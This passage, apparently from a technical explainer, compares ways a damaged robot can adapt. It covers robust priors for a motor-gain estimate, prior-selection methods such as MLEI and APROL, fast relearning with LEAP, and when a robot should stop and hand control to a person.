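In Cully and colleagues' method, each test is a separate trial. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) let the robot adapt while it walks towards its targets, without being returned to a starting point (*Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*). Their damaged robots recovered most of their ability to move around an arena with obstacles.

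### Avoiding what the self-model predicts badly

T-Resilience, the algorithm by Koos and colleagues, also keeps the old self-model, but it searches for gaits whose predictions need no correction. It favors gaits with a long predicted distance and a small expected gap between that and the real distance. It also rewards gaits that differ from the other candidates, so that the search doesn't settle too early. The robot tries a randomly chosen candidate after every 40 rounds of the search. The algorithm then picks from the gaits whose expected gap is small enough to trust, with a limit of 10 cm over a three-second walk.

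A run took about 20 minutes, including about 6 minutes of experiments on the robot. The resulting gaits typically covered 30 to 65 cm in three seconds, depending on the damage, while a standard gait covered at most 26 cm after damage. Cully and colleagues' robot adapted much faster, partly because they ran their search in simulation before the damage.

The old self-model also protects T-Resilience from misleading sensor readings. The robot used a camera to estimate how far it had moved, and a simpler search method found gaits that made the camera software greatly overestimate the distance. T-Resilience avoided such gaits because the measured distance didn't match the self-model's prediction. But the algorithm ignores the direction of the mismatch, so it will also avoid a gait that works much better than the self-model predicts.

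This approach works only if the robot can do its job with the parts that still behave as expected. When the robot lost a hind leg, it tipped over in about half of the test walks, and T-Resilience did not clearly outperform the simpler search. Koos and colleagues suggest updating the self-model after damage this severe, for instance with Bongard's method, which uses test movements to diagnose the damage.

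### Widening the prior

For the weakened motor, the simplest change is to raise the prior's sd from 0.05 to 0.25, which brings the estimate close to the readings' average. But a prior this wide discards the robot's information about healthy motors, so its estimates become less precise even when nothing is wrong. A better prior would stay narrow while the data agree with it and have less influence on the estimate when they don't.

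A mixture prior combines a narrow component with a wide one, which has weight w. It is one member of the ε-contamination class, with the contaminating distribution q fixed as the wide component.

*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) interprets w as the probability that the earlier information is irrelevant to the new case. For the motor, w would be the chance that damage has made the old knowledge useless.

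Suppose w is 10% and the wide component has a mean of 1.0 and an sd of 0.5. The prior predictive density of an average of 0.80 is 0.070 under the narrow component and 0.734 under the wide one. Bayes' rule then gives the wide component a new weight of:

0.10 × 0.734 / (0.10 × 0.734 + 0.90 × 0.070) = 0.54

The narrow component alone would give a gain estimate of 0.889, and the wide one 0.802. Weighting them by 0.46 and 0.54 gives 0.842.

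A heavy-tailed prior has a similar effect without separate components. The usual choice is a Student distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution near its centre but gives distant values more probability. The table compares these priors for five readings that average 0.80. The last column shows the posterior sd when the readings average 1.00 instead.

| Prior, centred on 1.0 | Posterior mean | Posterior sd | Probability that the gain exceeds 0.85 | Posterior sd, readings at 1.00 |
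|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, sd 0.05 | 0.889 | 0.033 | 0.88 | 0.033 |
| Normal, sd 0.25 | 0.806 | 0.044 | 0.16 | 0.044 |
| Student, 4 degrees of freedom, scale 0.05 | 0.844 | 0.047 | 0.46 | 0.034 |
| Mixture with 10% on the wide component | 0.842 | 0.059 | 0.48 | 0.034 |

With the mixture or the Student prior, the robot loses almost no precision when the motor is healthy, and it becomes less certain when the readings contradict the prior. The robot's lower bound on the gain is the posterior mean minus two standard deviations. The mixture reduces this bound from 0.822 to 0.724, so the robot now refuses the load that needed a gain of 0.82. If the readings kept averaging 0.80, the mixture's estimate would come within 0.01 of that value after 12 readings, compared with 76 for the original prior.

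The slope of a prior's log density shows why the tails matter, because it measures how strongly the prior pulls the estimate back towards its centre. At a distance d from the centre, the pull is:

normal prior: d / sd²

Student prior: (ν + 1) × d / (ν × scale² + d²)

Here ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At a gain of 0.80, the normal prior's pull is 80 and the Student prior's is 20. At a gain of 0.60, the normal prior's pull doubles to 160, while the Student prior's falls to about 12.

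The Student prior can still fail if its scale is far too small. With a scale of 0.005 instead of 0.05, the five readings would move the estimate only to about 0.98. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* proves that heavy tails that resolve a conflict over the prior's centre may not resolve one caused by an extremely narrow scale. It proposes a distribution that matches the normal in the middle and has constant tails, which can resolve both. The mixture also works in the motor example, as long as its wide component stays wide. With a narrow component of sd 0.005, the readings would shift more than 99% of the weight to the wide component and move the estimate to 0.80.

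The mixture's result depends on w. If the engineers had set w to 1%, the wide component would have ended with a weight of only 10%, and the estimate would have been 0.881. Maintenance records would be a better basis for w than a round number.

With all of these priors, the estimate moves toward the data when the two conflict, on the assumption that the data are right. The earlier set of readings in which a sensor dropout produced a value of −0.01 also averages 0.80, so the mixture would give the same estimate of 0.842 for what is probably a healthy motor. Engineers who distrust the sensor more than the motor should use a heavy-tailed distribution for the noise instead of the prior.

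### Replacing it with a prior from a prepared set

Widening the prior makes the robot rely less on its old knowledge, but gives it nothing specific to use instead. If engineers can anticipate some kinds of damage, they can simulate each one and prepare a prior for it. The robot then has to work out which prior fits.

The obvious method of choosing the prior with the highest likelihood, the one under which the results so far were most probable, can go wrong when a robot is damaged. Pautrat, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017) explain in *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search* that a damaged robot's first attempts usually fail, and the prior that best predicts a series of failures is one that predicts failure everywhere. A robot that adopted this prior would have no reason to expect any action to work.

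Their method, Most Likely Expected Improvement (MLEI), multiplies the likelihood by what the robot stands to gain:

score(x, prior) = likelihood of the results so far under the prior × expected improvement from x under the prior

The expected improvement is the average amount by which action x would beat the best result so far, counting an action that does no better as zero. The robot takes the action with the highest score under any of its priors. Suppose it has three priors after several poor walks:

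| Prior | Likelihood | Expected improvement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gait works | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| A middle leg is missing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| The robot is intact | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

MLEI picks the prior for a missing leg, which is plausible and predicts a gait worth trying. Likelihood alone would pick the prior under which no gait works, and expected improvement alone would pick the prior for the intact robot.

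Pautrat and colleagues first tested MLEI on a simulated arm with five joints that had to reach a target. MLEI had ten priors to choose from. One contained no knowledge, and each of the others described how to reach a different point, some close to the target and some on the far side of the arm. With MLEI, the arm came within 15 cm of the target after seven or eight trials. It took more than 20 trials when the prior was chosen at random each time or when no prior was used.

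They then used maps like Cully and colleagues' for a six-legged robot, with separate maps for the intact robot and for the loss of each leg. They compared MLEI with a method that had only a map of the intact robot.

| Test | Was there a prior for the actual damage? | MLEI compared with the intact-robot prior |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, middle leg removed | Yes | Better |
| Simulation, two legs shortened | No | About the same |
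| Real robot, rear leg missing | Yes | Clearly better |
| Real robot, rear leg shortened | No | Better |

The tie in simulation suggests that a large set of damage priors may add nothing when none of them matches. It also shows how useful the intact-robot prior can be. Each test on the real robot had only five runs, so the advantage for the shortened leg needs confirmation.

Part of MLEI's advantage may come from having more maps to choose from. In a related test on stairs, it outperformed a method that had been given the right prior. Pautrat and colleagues attribute this to MLEI having five maps for those stairs, some better than others, while the other method had one. Each map took 24 hours to make on a 16-core computer, though engineers can do this before the robot is deployed.

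MLEI needs separate trials, like the method of Cully and colleagues. Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret (2019), in *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics*, extended the idea to a robot that adapts on its way to a goal. In their algorithm, APROL, each prior is a repertoire, a list of short movements with the displacement that each should produce. The robot repeats four steps:

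1. Plan a path and choose the next point to reach.
2. For every movement in every repertoire, estimate the probability that it will lead to that point, using a Gaussian process to correct the repertoire's predictions.
3. Multiply this by a score for how well the repertoire has matched reality, with a bonus for repertoires that the robot has seldom used.
4. Carry out the best movement, record where the robot ends up and update the corrections.

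For a six-legged robot, the researchers prepared 57 repertoires for different combinations of leg damage and floor friction. In 40 simulated runs where none matched the exact situation, APROL did about as well as a version that had only a very close repertoire. It outperformed methods with a single randomly chosen repertoire. It also outperformed a version of itself that chose among repertoires without correcting them, so even a well-chosen replacement needs further learning.

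A real robot with a blocked leg reached its goal in all eight runs. It recovered up to 88% of the intact robot's ability, judged by the time it took.

Kaushik and colleagues warn that APROL may be no better than a single repertoire if none of its repertoires is close to the actual situation. Adding repertoires makes a close match more likely but can prolong the search. They also suggest learning the corrections only from recent observations. This would speed up the calculation and help the robot if something else changed, since its observations of the first fault would then be outdated.

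### Relearning the self-model

A robot that has changed in a way nobody anticipated may have to relearn its body. When Hu and colleagues retrained the network for their bent arm, they started from its old weights. They retrained it with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples from the damaged arm, and its predictions then followed the bent shape.

The largest of these samples was as big as the set used to develop the original model. At one image per second, 10,000 images would take nearly three hours. The arm also needed an outside camera and a plain background, which a robot in the field may not have. Until the model improves, the robot can't rely on it to predict collisions while moving to collect the images.

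Relearning makes most sense when the damage is permanent and the robot needs an accurate model for many tasks. A robot that only has to walk back to a workshop could use a compensating gait instead. Koos and colleagues likewise question whether a robot should revise its whole self-model when it needs to adapt only briefly.

*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* describes a much faster method for soft actuators made from a plastic lattice. Cutting or melting parts of the lattice changes the force that the actuator produces at a given shape, so a model of the intact actuator misjudges the forces on it. The method, LEAP, works as follows:

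1. Before deployment, train one network to summarise each pattern of damage in three numbers, and another to predict force from the actuator's shape and those numbers.
2. Choose 30 representative summaries, which give 30 different force predictions for any shape.
3. After damage, move the actuator and record its shape together with the true forces.
4. Find the weighted sum of the 30 predictions that best fits those forces.

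Only the 30 weights for each component of force change after the damage, and ordinary least squares can find them almost immediately. For one actuator, the whole process took 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of data collection. It reduced the average squared error by 87% compared with the old weights.

The researchers also built a robot wrist from six of these actuators and used it to sense contact while an arm traced a curved surface. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After they melted one actuator and cut another, the wrist failed before the end of the path with its old weights. With new weights, it again averaged 85% over three trials.

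LEAP is fast because most of the learning happens beforehand. Its training data included more than four hours of recordings from damaged actuators. It also needs reference forces after the damage, from a force sensor or a known weight. It adapted to glued repairs that weren't in its training data, but a lattice can break in only a limited number of places. Rigid robots can bend or crack in many more ways, so the result may not apply to them.

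### Using the same data twice

A serious objection to changing a prior after seeing the data is that the data count twice if they both shape the prior and update it.

Suppose the robot takes five motor readings that average 0.80 and replaces its prior with a normal distribution centred on 0.80, with an sd of 0.045, the standard error of that average. If it then updates this prior with the same five readings, it counts them twice, and its posterior sd falls to 0.032, the value that ten readings would justify.

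One reply is to choose the alternative priors before the data arrive. Nott and colleagues describe a proposal by Evans and Jang to prepare a series of priors, each less informative than the last, and stop at the first one that removes the conflict. They measure each step by how much rarer it makes conflicts. Raising the motor prior's standard deviation from 0.05 to about 0.062 would halve the rate of false conflicts when the motor is intact.

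Suppose the engineers had prepared priors with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The readings conflict with the narrowest (p = 0.003) but not with the second (p = 0.07), so the robot would use the second and estimate the gain at 0.833. The data still influence the choice of prior, but Nott and colleagues consider this influence very weak.

A mixture prior is set before the readings arrive and isn't changed afterward. Bayes' rule shifts weight between its two components, using each reading once. MLEI and APROL also use priors that engineers prepared beforehand, but each acts on whichever prior currently scores highest, which can hide how uncertain the choice is. If two priors fit almost equally well, a robot that follows only one may be overconfident.

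Nott and colleagues also defend some unplanned changes to the prior. People build their first model with limited time and thought, and a conflict can prompt them to use knowledge they had left out. An engineer who sees the low readings might remember that the robot fell the day before. The fall is a legitimate reason to change the prior because the engineer knew about it independently of the readings. If the readings are the only reason for the change, the robot can use them to choose the new prior and then take fresh readings to update it.

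### When to stop and hand over to a person

A robot needs a minimum standard of performance that doesn't depend on its own predictions. Cully and colleagues' stopping rule compares a gait with the best speed the robot still predicts for any gait, and failed tests can lower all those predictions. A badly damaged robot might come to expect no more than 0.10 m/s and then accept a gait of 0.095 m/s. If the mission requires 0.15 m/s, the robot should stop and call for help.

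The number of trials also needs a limit, which should be lower when failures are dangerous. Eight slow walks on a flat floor do little harm, but the robot without a hind leg tipped over in about half of its tests. Choosing actions more carefully doesn't remove this risk. Even LoSBO, which checks safety without using the learned prior, must start from an action that is still safe, and after serious damage it may take a person to confirm that one exists.

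A person should also take over when none of the prepared explanations fits. For example, motor readings averaging −0.5 would be about three predictive standard deviations from the centre of even the mixture's wide component. A motor that seems to move against its commands suggests reversed wiring or a faulty sensor, so fitting a lower gain would be a mistake. The robot also needs help when it can't tell a weak motor from a biased sensor and the next load is heavy.

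A robot can keep working after it hands control to a person. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that an operator could replace APROL's route planner and give commands such as "move left", while the robot works out how to follow them with its damaged body. They have in mind places such as space, the deep sea and radioactive areas, where nobody can reach the robot to repair it.

Repair, where it is possible, changes the machine again. The LEAP researchers cut five actuators and glued them back together. Three ended up stiffer than they were originally and two softer, with changes of 6 to 12%. A repaired robot should therefore take new readings before it returns to its prior from before the damage.
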